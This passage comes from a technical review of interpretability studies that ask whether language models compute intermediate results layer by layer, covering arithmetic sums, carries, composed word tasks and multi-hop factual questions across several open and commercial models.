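In plain sums, Llama models don't seem to need earlier tokens in this way. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a model's computation they could remove before it failed on sums of three numbers. They mainly used Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers and stores each number in these sums as a single token.

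First they removed the exchange of information about particular numbers in the lower layers. In a sum like 42 + 20 + 15, they replaced the state at each token with an average over many other sums that had the same token in that place:

h̃(i, ℓ) = average of h(i, ℓ) over sums with the same token at position i

After the replacement, the state at "20" still encodes a 20 in the middle of a three-number sum, but it contains no information about the 42. If the model had already computed 62 there, the averaging would erase it. The model could still do the sums when the replacement covered up to the first 15 layers, but accuracy collapsed when the researchers extended it to 16.

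In the layers above, they then allowed only the last token to attend to the other numbers, and this did no further harm. Finally, they reduced the number of layers in which it could do so, and found that two were enough (layers 15 and 16, counting from 0). In the remaining 15 layers, the last token received no further information from the other tokens. This reduced model still solved 99.5% of the A + B + C sums that the full model solves. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same reduction preserved between 96.7% and 99.5% of the correct answers for all four combinations of plus and minus.

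The full model relies on the same layers. When Mamidanna and colleagues cut the last token's attention to the other tokens at layer 15 alone, accuracy dropped sharply on every task. They also found three attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention) in these layers, each focused on a different one of the three numbers.

Research on factual questions had suggested that models find one fact in earlier layers, pass it to the last token and look up the next fact in later layers. If sums worked the same way, the model would form 62 at the token "20" and add 15 to it later. Erasing the 62 should then ruin the answer, but it didn't. Mamidanna and colleagues therefore see no such hopping between layers in arithmetic.

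Mamidanna and colleagues' experiment shows that the model doesn't need a partial sum at an earlier token, but it doesn't rule out a partial sum at the last token. The last token has all three numbers by layer 16, and the answer is usually among the logit lens's top three tokens from around layer 24. Two additions in sequence would fit in the layers between. The experiment tracked only the answer in those layers, so it doesn't show whether the last token computes 62 before 77.

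The result also doesn't extend to problems like the one about Sara's pens. The reduced model solved at most 2% of the word problems that the full model solves, such as one in which John gives some of his cookies to Jane. It did no better on short Python programs. These problems had only two numbers, so difficult arithmetic doesn't explain the failures. The model apparently needs its lower layers to connect the tokens of a story before it can calculate.

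### Steps along a diagonal

Lin and colleagues found a much clearer stepwise pattern in small models they trained from scratch. These models had the 12-layer design of GPT-2 and learned chains of one to five additions and subtractions, with each line following from the one before. All calculations were modulo 23, so values wrapped around after 22 and each fitted into one token. The trained model solved all new problems with up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven. Its training included no problems with six or seven steps, so memorised answers can't explain its accuracy on them.

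Lin and colleagues traced the calculation by changing the first number of a problem and patching blocks of states two tokens wide and two layers high. The blocks that affected the answer lay along a diagonal in the grid of positions and layers. The end of each line affected the answer at a higher layer than the end of the line before it.

The same diagonal would appear if the model passed the first number along from line to line. Lin and colleagues therefore changed the numbers in the first two lines without changing the second result. For example, a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5 and a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10 both give d = 15. Swapping the states at the end of the second line had little effect on the answer when d was the same, but a strong effect when d was different. Those states therefore pass on mainly the value of d, which is an intermediate value in the strict sense.

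They also limited how far back each token could attend. Each line takes six tokens, so a six-token window covers only the current line. With that window, the model could no longer solve the problems at all. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached the result of the previous line.

In this model, the calculation moves up through the layers and to the right at the same time, and each result feeds the next one. But this depended on the order of the lines in training. A model trained on shuffled lines solved only 43% of five-step problems, even when the lines came in the right order, and its errors suggested that it was adding up the numbers with their written signs.

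### Column sums, carries and digits

A single long addition has its own intermediate values. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model from 2025, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time, from left to right. For each digit it needs the sum of the digits in that column and the carry from the columns to the right, whose answer digits it hasn't written yet. In 456 + 378 + 289 = 1123, for example, the hundreds column adds up to 9 and the carry is 2, which makes 11, so the model writes a 1 in that column.

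If the model computed these values stepwise, the column sum and the carry should appear at earlier layers than the digit. Wen and colleagues trained probes for all three at every layer and found that their accuracy rose together at layer 24. Up to layer 23, the probes for the column sum and the digit did little better than guessing. Accuracy for the carry was more uneven through the middle layers but peaked at the same layer as the others.

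Such a tie is compatible with stepwise computation, because a single layer can complete both steps. The probes might also have caused it. Those in the layer-by-layer comparison had hidden layers, so they could have added the column sum and the carry themselves as soon as both were present. However, a linear probe, which is less able to do this addition, could also read the digit from about layer 24.

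The digit was not readable with the logit lens until about layer 30. A researcher who looked for the column sum with a probe and for the digit with the logit lens would have reported a gap of six layers, caused entirely by the choice of readouts. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which carries and the overall sum became readable to probes almost together, at around layers 16 to 19, but the answer reached first place in the logit lens only at layers 23 to 31.

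The carry may not come from a chain of steps either. A person would start with the units, which add up to 23 in the example, carry 2 to the tens, which makes 22, and carry 2 again. Wen and colleagues propose that the model instead estimates the carry in one go, as a weighted sum of the columns to the right:

Φ = 20/10 + 23/100 = 2.23

Rounding this down gives the correct carry of 2. If the estimate is slightly noisy, most mistakes should occur when Φ is close to a whole number, because a small error then changes the carry by 1. The mistakes were concentrated there, and a curve that assumes a typical error of 0.05 in Φ accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate. A model that worked column by column and sometimes lost a carry would also fail in some of these cases, so the pattern doesn't rule out that method. But it fits a calculation with few sequential steps, which would show little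 layer order.

### Why the experiments differ

The experiments agree fairly well that the last token, which produces the answer, shows no sign of the calculation until roughly half to two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. In Llama 3 8B, the numbers reach this token at layers 15 and 16 of 32, and Llama 3.1 8B starts to use a stored difference at about the same depth. The first computed value rises at layer 20 or later in Yu's Mistral model, and the column sums appear at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

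The studies disagree on whether intermediate values appear before the answer, and much of the disagreement comes from differences between their tasks. Adding three numbers produces a partial sum only if the model adds two of them first. The difference in a number sequence is harder to avoid, because the model has to compute it before adding it. Llama 3.1 8B, which was tested on both kinds of task, can add three numbers without a partial sum at earlier tokens, but it stores the difference in a sequence at an earlier token. Whether this model computes stepwise should therefore be asked about each task separately.

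Differences in training explain another part of the disagreement. The clearest sequences of steps come from Yu's Mistral model, which was trained on written steps, and from the small models of Lin and colleagues, which were trained only on problems whose lines followed the order of the calculation. Ordinary text is much less regular than this training data.

Different readouts can give different results for the same model and task. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* found the intermediate result most often at layers 18 and 19 of Llama 3.2-3B when using the logit lens, but a linear probe could predict it well right after the first layer. The probe's early success is probably weak evidence that the model had computed the result by then. The probe had to predict the size of the result, and a weighted sum of two digits approximates their product well,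 explaining 88% of the variation for random digits from 1 to 9. A probe with access to copies of the digits could therefore score highly before the model had multiplied anything.

Most of these experiments used fairly small open models, and many of their problems could be solved by adding signed numbers. The expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 can't be solved that way because it includes multiplication, and Gurnee and colleagues did find its intermediate values in order in Claude Opus 4.5.

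## Are subtasks carried out in order across layers?

Outside arithmetic, Yang and colleagues tested four small open models on tasks that combine two different operations on words. In one task, the model has to find the opposite of a word and capitalise it, so "fast" gives the intermediate value "slow" and the answer "Slow". Yang and colleagues conclude that models carry out such subtasks one after another in successive layers, which they call an internal chain-of-thought. Pan and colleagues accept this conclusion in their survey. However, only one of the three methods Yang and colleagues used to reach it measures the order in which the intermediate and final words appear.

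The prompts never name the operations. Each prompt contains five examples of an input with its final answer, such as "good → Bad", and then a new input. The examples leave out the intermediate values, so the model has to infer both steps from the final answers. There are 15 tasks in four groups:

| Group | Tasks | Example input | Result of first step | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a word or fact, then change its case | 5 | fast | slow | Slow |
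| Pick an item from a list, then recall something about it | 4 | artistic, captain, bring | artistic | creative |
| Pick an item from a list, then change its letters | 2 | spicy, cowardly, hoop | hoop | h |
| Recall a word or country, then translate it | 4 | Cenepa River | Peru | Pérou |

Yang and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on 500 prompts per task and repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

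### Learning a rule and applying it

When a model solves a task from examples, it has to do two things. It extracts a rule from the examples, and it applies that rule to the new input. Yang and colleagues write this as

θ = A(examples), y = f(x; θ)

Here A is the process that extracts the rule, θ is the model's internal encoding of the rule, and f applies it to the input x to give the answer y.

In a task that requires a model to find a word's antonym and then capitalise it, there are two questions about order. One is whether the model learns the antonym rule at a lower layer than the capitalisation rule. The other is whether it computes "slow" at a lower layer than "Slow". The answers could differ, since a model might have both rules by layer 12 and then apply them one at a time, or it might learn the rules at different layers and apply both together near the top. Only the order in which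 the model applies the rules bears directly on stepwise computation.

Yang and colleagues studied learning by masking the examples and by patching a state from one task into another. They used the logit lens to study application.

### Hiding the examples from a given layer onwards

*Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the masking method to find the layer by which a model has recognised that its task is translation. The method blocks attention to the examples from a chosen layer ℓ upwards by adding −∞ to the attention scores for the example tokens, which reduces their weights to zero. From layer ℓ upwards, the model can use only the information from the examples that the layers below ℓ have already moved to later positions.

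If the mask starts at the bottom layer, the model can't use the examples to work out what to do with "fast". If it starts near the top, the model has already collected the information it needs and answers "Slow". As the starting layer moves up, a model that learns both rules at once should switch directly from useless output to "Slow", while one that learns the antonym rule first should answer "slow" over some range of layers in between.

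Yang and colleagues found such a range across their tasks. As they moved the start of the mask upwards, accuracy on the intermediate answer fell and accuracy on the final answer rose, so the two curves crossed.

Masking is an intervention, so it gives better evidence than a readout does that the model needs certain information. Suppose a model outputs "slow" when the mask starts at layer 14 and "Slow" when it starts at layer 18. Then the model must collect information needed for the capital letter in layers 14 to 17. But this doesn't show when the model computes "slow", because the layers above the mask still run and any of them could apply the antonym rule.

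The X shape also doesn't show which rule the model applies first. Capitalising "fast" and then finding its opposite gives the same answer as finding the opposite first. Yang and colleagues didn't assume that models follow the order in the task description, so they counted the result of either subtask alone as an intermediate answer.

The model may also answer "slow" because, with only part of the information from the examples, it mistakes the task for a plain antonym task. Models make this kind of mistake even when they can see all the examples. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models prompts that mixed examples of two simple tasks with examples of the combined task. One combined task was to replace two words with their opposites and swap them. The models often did only one of the two operations, and did so more often when the prompt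 contained more examples of that operation. For Llama-13B, a model from 2023, average accuracy on combined tasks fell by 7.5% as the number of examples per simple task rose from 2 to 30. An answer that matches the intermediate value can therefore come from choosing the wrong task rather than from stopping halfway through a two-step calculation.

Yang and colleagues also applied masking to more realistic instructions from TRACE, a benchmark in which each prompt has a task and a list of constraints. One prompt asks for an introduction to Beijing in the JSON data format, without opinions. They chose 69 prompts with constraints on format, on what to include, and on tone and style, and masked only the constraints while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote its answers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, scored how well the answers met each constraint on a scale from 0 to 10. The format score rose sharply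 when the mask started between layers 17 and 20 of 28, while the other two scores rose gradually.

This suggests that the model takes in different kinds of instruction at different depths. However, the constraints in TRACE don't form a chain. A model doesn't need to settle a text's tone before formatting it as JSON, so no intermediate value has to come first. The answers are also long, and each word the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer. The test supports the finding about learning, in one model, but adds little evidence about the order of dependent steps.

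### Moving a combined task into a simple one

In the second method, cross-task patching, Yang and colleagues ran a model on 100 prompts for a combined task, such as antonym plus capital letter, and averaged the last-token states at each layer. Because the input words differ between prompts, the average should mostly contain what the prompts share, which is the task. They then gave the model a new word with no examples and replaced its state at one layer with this average. If the model produced antonyms, the average must have contained something that works as an antonym rule.

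They tested this on 500 new inputs per subtask and measured the result as a strength:

strength = (best patched accuracy − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with five examples − accuracy without examples)

Suppose a model finds 10% of antonyms without examples, 80% with five examples, and 66% with the patched state. The strength is then (66 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 0.8. A strength of 1 means the patched state works as well as five examples.

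Yang and colleagues report an average strength of 0.66. This figure covers six of the tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. Across all 15 tasks, the average is 0.60 for that model, 0.57 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.53 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 for Mistral-7B. These averages combine very different values, as some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B illustrate:

| Combined task | Strength, first subtask | Strength, second subtask |
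|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then capital letter | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Country's capital, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Landmark's country, then French | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Last item, then country's capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Last item, then landmark's country | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Last item, then capital letters | 0.44 | 0.99 |

In most tasks, only one of the two subtasks transfers well. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may depend on the type of subtask, or that the model's encoding of the second step may be tied to the result of the first.

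The high values in the list tasks have a simpler explanation. The test of the second subtask gives the model a single word or country instead of a list. The last item of a one-item list is the item itself, so for "Peru" the combined task and the subtask have the same answer, "Lima". A state that encodes only the combined task would therefore score close to 1, even without a separate rule for finding capitals.

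The antonym task is better evidence of separate rules. A state that encodes only "give the opposite, capitalised" should make the model answer "Slow". If the scoring counts the wrong case as an error, a strength of 0.92 means the model usually answered "slow", so the antonym rule had an effect without the capitalisation rule. The same state gave only 0.24 for capitalisation, so the reverse works much less well. In Mistral-7B the two values were 0.26 and 0.35, so neither rule transferred well.

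Even a perfect strength would not show the order of the subtasks, because the formula uses the best layer for each subtask and drops the layer number. The strengths would be the same if the antonym rule worked best at a higher layer than the capitalisation rule.

*Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) tests more directly whether a model relies on its subtasks. It trained a transformer on prompts that showed examples of the subtasks before examples of the combined task. Probes suggested that the model's earlier layers process the subtask information and later computation combines it. The model failed at the combined task when the subtasks in the prompt had the wrong parameters, so it did use the subtask information, though its training was designed to encourage this.

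### The order in which the words appear

To study how the model applies subtasks, Yang and colleagues compared the logit lens curves for the intermediate and final answers at the last token. In the task of giving a country's capital in lower case, "Paris" would be the intermediate answer for France and "paris" the final one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the intermediate answer ranked highest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later. Yang and colleagues report this pattern across their tasks.

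Stepwise computation would produce this order. But "Paris" and "paris" are the same word, and a model might favour the usual spelling in its middle layers whatever the task, then adjust it to fit the prompt in the final layers. In six of the 15 tasks, the two answers differ only in capitalisation.

The four translation tasks have a similar problem. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) gave two 8-billion-parameter models a one-step task, translating single words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, 91.6% of the correct answers had appeared at an earlier layer in another language. About half of the correct words at these earlier layers were English, and the switch to the target language came mostly in the last four layers. The 91.6% is probably somewhat too high, because a word spelled the same in two languages could count as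 a match in the wrong one. Still, English words often come first even when the task doesn't call for them. If "slow" appears before the Spanish "lento", this may reflect the model's usual route to a Spanish word, and would probably also happen in a task without an antonym step.

Such a route is still a sequence of computations, and the model may well need the English word to reach the Spanish one. But this doesn't show that the model has split a new task into its two subtasks and arranged them in order across its layers. The pattern may also occur in larger models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that abstract concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are replaced in the final layers by representations tied to the next output.

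In the remaining five tasks, the intermediate and final answers are different words, such as "artistic" and "creative", but the intermediate answer is an item from the list in the prompt, so the logit lens may be picking up a copied word. Copying the right item to the last token could be how the model carries out the first step, or it could be a by-product of reading the list. None of the 15 tasks has an intermediate answer that is both absent from the prompt and different in meaning from the final answer.

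The logit lens evidence is also correlational, because Yang and colleagues did not replace "slow" with another word inside the model to see whether the answer changed to match. Their interventions changed only the model's information about the task.

### When the intermediate result is missing

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used tasks whose two results are easier to tell apart. In one, the model must give the birth year of a film's director. For *Cape Fear*, the intermediate value is Martin Scorsese and the answer is 1942. The 18 tasks also included antonyms with translation and arithmetic such as 2 × (x + 10). Each prompt gave ten examples of inputs and final answers, again without naming the steps. The main model was Llama 3.2 3B, which Yang and colleagues had also tested.

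Even when the model could do both steps separately, it failed at the combined task in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. On a smaller set of four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for one with 405 billion, but most of the improvement came at smaller sizes.

Khandelwal and Pavlick then examined the cases where the model got both steps and the combined task right. Twelve tasks had enough such cases. They applied the logit lens at every token from the new input to the end of the prompt and, for each layer, took the intermediate value's best rank across those tokens. Where the order of the steps could vary, they looked for both possible intermediate values. They left out cases where two of the values begin with the same token, such as "modern" and "moderno".

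The intermediate value was clearly readable in some tasks but not in others. When the model had to find the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared before the answer in nearly every case. In the film task, the director almost never appeared. The results also differed between adding 10 and adding 100 before doubling, although the two calculations have the same structure.

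Khandelwal and Pavlick found that individual cases were also mostly clear-cut. In 82% of cases, the intermediate value's best rank at any layer was either in the top two or below tenth. They conclude that the model sometimes computes the intermediate value and sometimes goes directly from the input to the answer. Accuracy was only weakly related to which it did, and the intermediate value was often readable even when the model got the combined task wrong.

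What decides which route a model takes? Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that it depends on how the model encodes words. If e(x) is the vector that represents the input at the bottom of the model, and u(y) is the vector that the output step uses for the answer, some tasks roughly follow a simple rule:

u(y) ≈ e(x) + t

The vector t is the same for every input in the task, so the model could in principle get from input to answer by adding t, without an intermediate value. Khandelwal and Pavlick estimated t from 100 cases per task and tested the rule on the remaining cases. The better the rule worked, the less readable the intermediate value tended to be. How well the rule worked explained 65% of the variation in readability between tasks (r² = 0.65), and the figures for four other models were similar.

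This relationship is strong, but it is based on about a dozen tasks, and it doesn't show that the model adds such a vector. A fixed shift can also fit well just because the answers in a task have similar vectors. Birth years may be an example. Llama 3 models split 1942 into "194" and "2", and Khandelwal and Pavlick used only the first token of each answer, which is the same for everyone born in the 1940s.

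The split also weakens the evidence that the model skips the director. The model needs only the decade of birth to produce "194", and it might estimate that from the film's age. It produces the last digit in the next forward pass, at a token Khandelwal and Pavlick did not examine. They also searched for each name by its first token, so they would have missed Scorsese if the model represents him without making "Martin" a likely word. Repeating the analysis with Patchscopes gave broadly similar patterns across tasks, but a weaker link with the word vectors (r² = 0.30).

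Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested whether the model uses the intermediate values that they could read. For example, one can take the state that represents "authentic" when the model is computing the German opposite of "bogus", and insert it when the model is computing the Spanish opposite of another word. If the model uses the inserted value, the score of "auténtico", the Spanish for "authentic", should rise. On average, in tasks of this kind, the score of the original answer fell by 0.95 and the score of the answer that fits the inserted value rose by 0.20. The score of the correct answer from the other run, here the German word, rose by 0.24. The inserted state therefore carried an opposite that the model could translate into Spanish, but also some information about the task or answer it came from.

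The effects were smaller in tasks about products and the companies that make them. In these tasks, patching had a larger effect when the intermediate value was readable than when it was not, as one would expect if the model computes the answer without it in the unreadable cases. But Khandelwal and Pavlick chose the layer and position for the patch from cases with readable values. If the model forms the company name elsewhere in the other cases, the patch may have missed it.

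## Do linking facts appear before the answer in multi-hop questions?

Questions that chain several facts are a cleaner test than Yang and colleagues' word tasks because the intermediate value is a different entity from the answer and does not appear in the prompt. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model could first find that John Lennon performed the song, then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Each lookup is called a hop, and Lennon is the bridge entity, the unstated link between the two hops.

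If the model computes stepwise, Lennon should exist at a lower layer than Ono. A broader version of this idea is the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis, under which each hop has its own group of layers and the groups run in the order of the hops. For a question with k hops:

e(i+1) = F_i(e(i), r(i)), for i = 0, …, k − 1

Here e(0) is the entity named in the question, r(i) is a relation such as "performer of", F_i is the computation done by one group of layers, and e(k) is the answer. Results from two-hop questions and from small purpose-built models support the hypothesis fairly well, but results from longer questions in a general-purpose model are harder to reconcile with it.

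### Finding the performer before the spouse

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and gave them to six models from 2023 and 2024. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer from part of the text. For example, a model that completed "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" didn't need the whole chain to get the answer.

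They then used Patchscopes to look for Lennon and Ono at two tokens. One was the last token of "Imagine", the first place where the model has read everything it needs to identify Lennon. The other was the last token of the prompt. For questions that the models answered correctly, these are the mean layers at which each entity first became readable:

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Bridge entity at last token | Answer at last token |
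|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appeared at the first token about 4 to 9 layers before the answer appeared at the last one. At the last token alone, however, the answer became readable before the bridge entity in three of the models. This is still consistent with stepwise computation, because the model can find the bridge entity at an earlier token and use it at the last one. A test that examined only the last token would therefore have given the wrong order for those three models.

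The two averages come from partly different questions, because the bridge entity was readable at the first token in only 46% to 75% of the correctly answered questions, depending on the model, and the answer at the last token in 71% to 86%. Biran and colleagues also inserted each state at every layer of the second prompt, generated three texts each time, and counted a success if any text named the entity. In a 32-layer model, that is about 96 attempts per state. Making so many attempts helps find entities that are hard to read, but it also makes chance matches more likely, so the true onset layers may be higher.

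For the answer to depend on Lennon, information about him has to reach the last token. Biran and colleagues tested for this transfer in three ways, including stopping the last token from attending to "Imagine" in seven neighbouring layers at a time. At least one method detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions. In Llama 3 8B, the transfer first appeared at layer 10 on average, between the mean layers for the bridge entity and the answer.

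### Replacing Texas with California

Interventions on the bridge entity give stronger evidence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer is Austin, and the bridge entity is Texas.

They built a replacement model, an approximate copy of Haiku in which 30 million units called features replace the MLPs. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. For any prompt, the researchers can then graph which features strengthen which others. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together raised the score of "Austin".

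Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested its main links in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the features for naming a capital weakened and the Texas features hardly changed. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

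This result gives evidence about layer order without requiring a threshold for when a value counts as readable. If changing Texas to California changes the answer to match, then some of the computation that produces the answer must happen in later layers than those that represent the state.

The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut in parallel on this question. In any test based on readouts, the shortcut could make "Austin" readable early even if the model relies mostly on the route through Texas.

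Dallas is one example, which the researchers selected because their method worked well on it. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment shows that a commercial model can use a bridge entity within one forward pass, but not how often models do so.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, looked for the part of the network that carries the bridge entity to the answer, using thousands of questions in five languages. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, both from 2024. They gave each attention head a score based on its importance in three kinds of prompt:

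score = z(first hop alone) + z(whole question) − z(second hop alone)

Here z puts the three importance values on a common scale. The third kind of prompt states the bridge entity, so a head that carries a bridge entity the model has inferred should be less important for those prompts.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the selected heads with averages. This damaged the models' predictions of the answer 39 to 89 times as much as doing the same to random heads in the same layers. Amplifying the selected heads also corrected up to 51.7% of a model's wrong answers in another language to questions it had answered correctly in English.

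The selected heads clearly matter for two-hop questions, but it is less certain that they all carry bridge entities. A head's importance on the whole question had a 0.96 correlation with the full score used to rank it, so the score may also have selected heads with other roles, such as processing the relation.

### Finding the bridge entity too late

Models often fail two-hop questions even when they know both facts. Kim and colleagues' English set had 10,059 questions for which Llama 3.1 70B could answer each hop separately and did not get the answer from an incomplete question. The model answered only 35% of the full questions correctly.

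Biran and colleagues suspected that models fail some questions because they identify the bridge entity too late. Suppose a model stores the fact about Lennon's spouse mainly in its lower layers. If it identifies Lennon only at layer 12, the layers that could have retrieved his spouse may already have run. In four of the six models, the bridge entity did appear later in questions the model failed than in those it answered correctly. The largest relative delay was in Llama 3 8B, from layer 8.9 to 11.9, followed by Pythia 12B, from 5.0 to 6.3. In the other two models, it appeared slightly earlier in failed questions.

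To test this idea, they developed back-patching. They ran a question the model had answered incorrectly and stored a state from a later layer. They then reran the question, inserted the stored state at a lower layer of the same token, and let the model continue. This gave the lower layers a second chance to look up a fact, using a state the model had already processed further.

For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and token, at least one combination of layers produced the correct answer. This range overstates how well any particular combination works, because the researchers tried them all on each question and needed only one to succeed. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations, so if each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, about 39% of the questions would get at least one correct answer by luck.

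Neighbouring combinations probably give similar results, so luck should matter less than this calculation suggests. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at the last token also worked best when it moved a state from an upper layer to a lower one, as the timing explanation predicts. Still, it is hard to say how many failures were due to timing without knowing how often the same number of random replacements would succeed.

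Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found better evidence for the timing explanation by training a small, 8-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The inputs correspond to "Imagine, performer, spouse", so the model can find the bridge entity at "performer", before it reads "spouse". The training data contained every fact on its own, but its two-hop questions used only some of them.

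The logit lens showed the bridge entity clearly at the first relation by layer 5, and the answer began to rise at the second relation only after that layer. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the layer-5 state at the first relation with one from a different fact that led to the same entity. In the fully trained model, the answer usually stayed the same after this swap, but random noise in the same place disrupted it. This means the later layers depended on this state and could use the bridge entity regardless of which fact had led to it.

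The model learned to answer new two-hop questions only if the second fact had appeared in two-hop training questions. Otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model could recall the fact. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to which layers learned the fact. For a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-hop question, the bridge entity isn't available until layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They never learned to do this for facts that appeared in training only on their own.

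They tested this explanation by training the upper layers further on the missing facts, presented as internal states instead of words. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially, although the training included no two-hop questions. In this small model, then, the order of the hops also explains why some questions fail.

### Four hops in successive layers

A two-hop question has only one intermediate value. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on questions with up to four hops. Their data described 500 invented people, with facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The people formed five levels of 100, and each of 20 relations linked a person to someone in the next level. A four-hop question might be "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the mentor of Jennifer?"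 Every name was a single token, so the model could give its answer in one forward pass.

After training on 2 million of the 16 million possible four-hop questions, the model answered every held-out test question correctly. It can't have done this by memorising complete questions and their answers.

Yao and colleagues then trained linear probes at every layer and token. At the last token of the prompt, they could decode all three bridge entities and the answer. Probe accuracy was low at the tokens between Jennifer's name and the last token, so the model seems to run the whole chain at that last token.

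To find out when the model uses each entity, they replaced the state at that token with the state from a question whose chain differed in only one entity. For example, the original chain might lead from Jennifer through Adam, Helen and Liam to Emma, while the other has Joel in place of Helen. Replacing the state while it encodes Adam or Liam makes little difference, because both chains contain them. Replacing it while it encodes the second entity puts Joel where Helen should be, so the next lookup goes wrong. The model therefore relies on the second entity in the layers where the replacement harms the answer.

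Changing the first entity had its strongest effect at layer 1 and little effect above it. The second entity mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3, and the third and fourth at successively deeper layers. The patching results match the probe results and also show when each value stops being needed. This is the clearest evidence so far that a transformer can run a chain of lookups in the order of the hops.

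The number of layers also affected accuracy. In a smaller version of the task, a 3-layer model got 96% of two-hop questions right but only 38% of four-hop ones, while a 5-layer model got 95% of four-hop questions right. Yao and colleagues also proved, under an assumption about attention, that the number of layers has to grow with the number of hops.

The amount of training data required is the main reason for caution about larger models. Two-hop questions took 20,000 training examples to learn, three-hop questions 200,000 and four-hop questions 2 million. With 1 million four-hop examples, accuracy was only 6%. Training on shorter questions first reduced the number of four-hop examples needed to 100,000. So many examples were needed mostly because there were so many possible combinations of relations. When the first two relations were the same in every question, 20,000 four-hop examples were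 enough.

Ordinary text may not provide this kind of practice. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that after training on a trillion tokens, most models with 8 billion parameters recalled the individual facts almost perfectly but still scored near chance on two-hop questions about birth years. A general-purpose model that answers such questions correctly may have learned to chain the facts or found another way to the answer.

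### Answers that appear too early

Much of the evidence against hop-aligned circuits comes from *Layer-Order Inversion*, in which Liu and colleagues tested GPT-J, a 28-layer model from 2021, and Llama 3 8B. They used MQuAKE, a dataset of questions with up to four hops and known bridge entities, and analysed the questions for which a model correctly answered both the full question and a question about each separate fact.

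Like Biran and colleagues, they applied Patchscopes at the last token of the subject (the entity named in the question) and at the last token of the question. The table gives the mean earliest layer for the first bridge entity at the subject and for the answer at the last token of the question. The filtered figures use only the 10% of Patchscopes outputs most similar to each question.

| Model | Hops | Questions answered correctly | First bridge | Answer | First bridge, filtered | Answer, filtered |
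|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 5.43 | 11.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 4.67 | 7.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.88 | 5.10 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.91 | 9.52 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.41 | 6.54 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 4.58 | 11.57 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appears before the answer in both models, as expected. But on four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer appears before the first bridge entity, although it should depend on three bridge entities in turn. Liu and colleagues call this a layer-order inversion. If the readings are correct, this early answer can't have come from the bridge entity at the subject, because a state at layer 5 or 6 can't influence a state at layer 4.

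Llama 3 8B also shows a reversed order within the last token. On four-hop questions, the three bridge entities first appear there at layers 19.43, 13.18 and 6.08, and the answer at layer 4.24. This is less of a problem for stepwise computation, but it is the opposite of the last-token order in Yao and colleagues' GPT-2 model.

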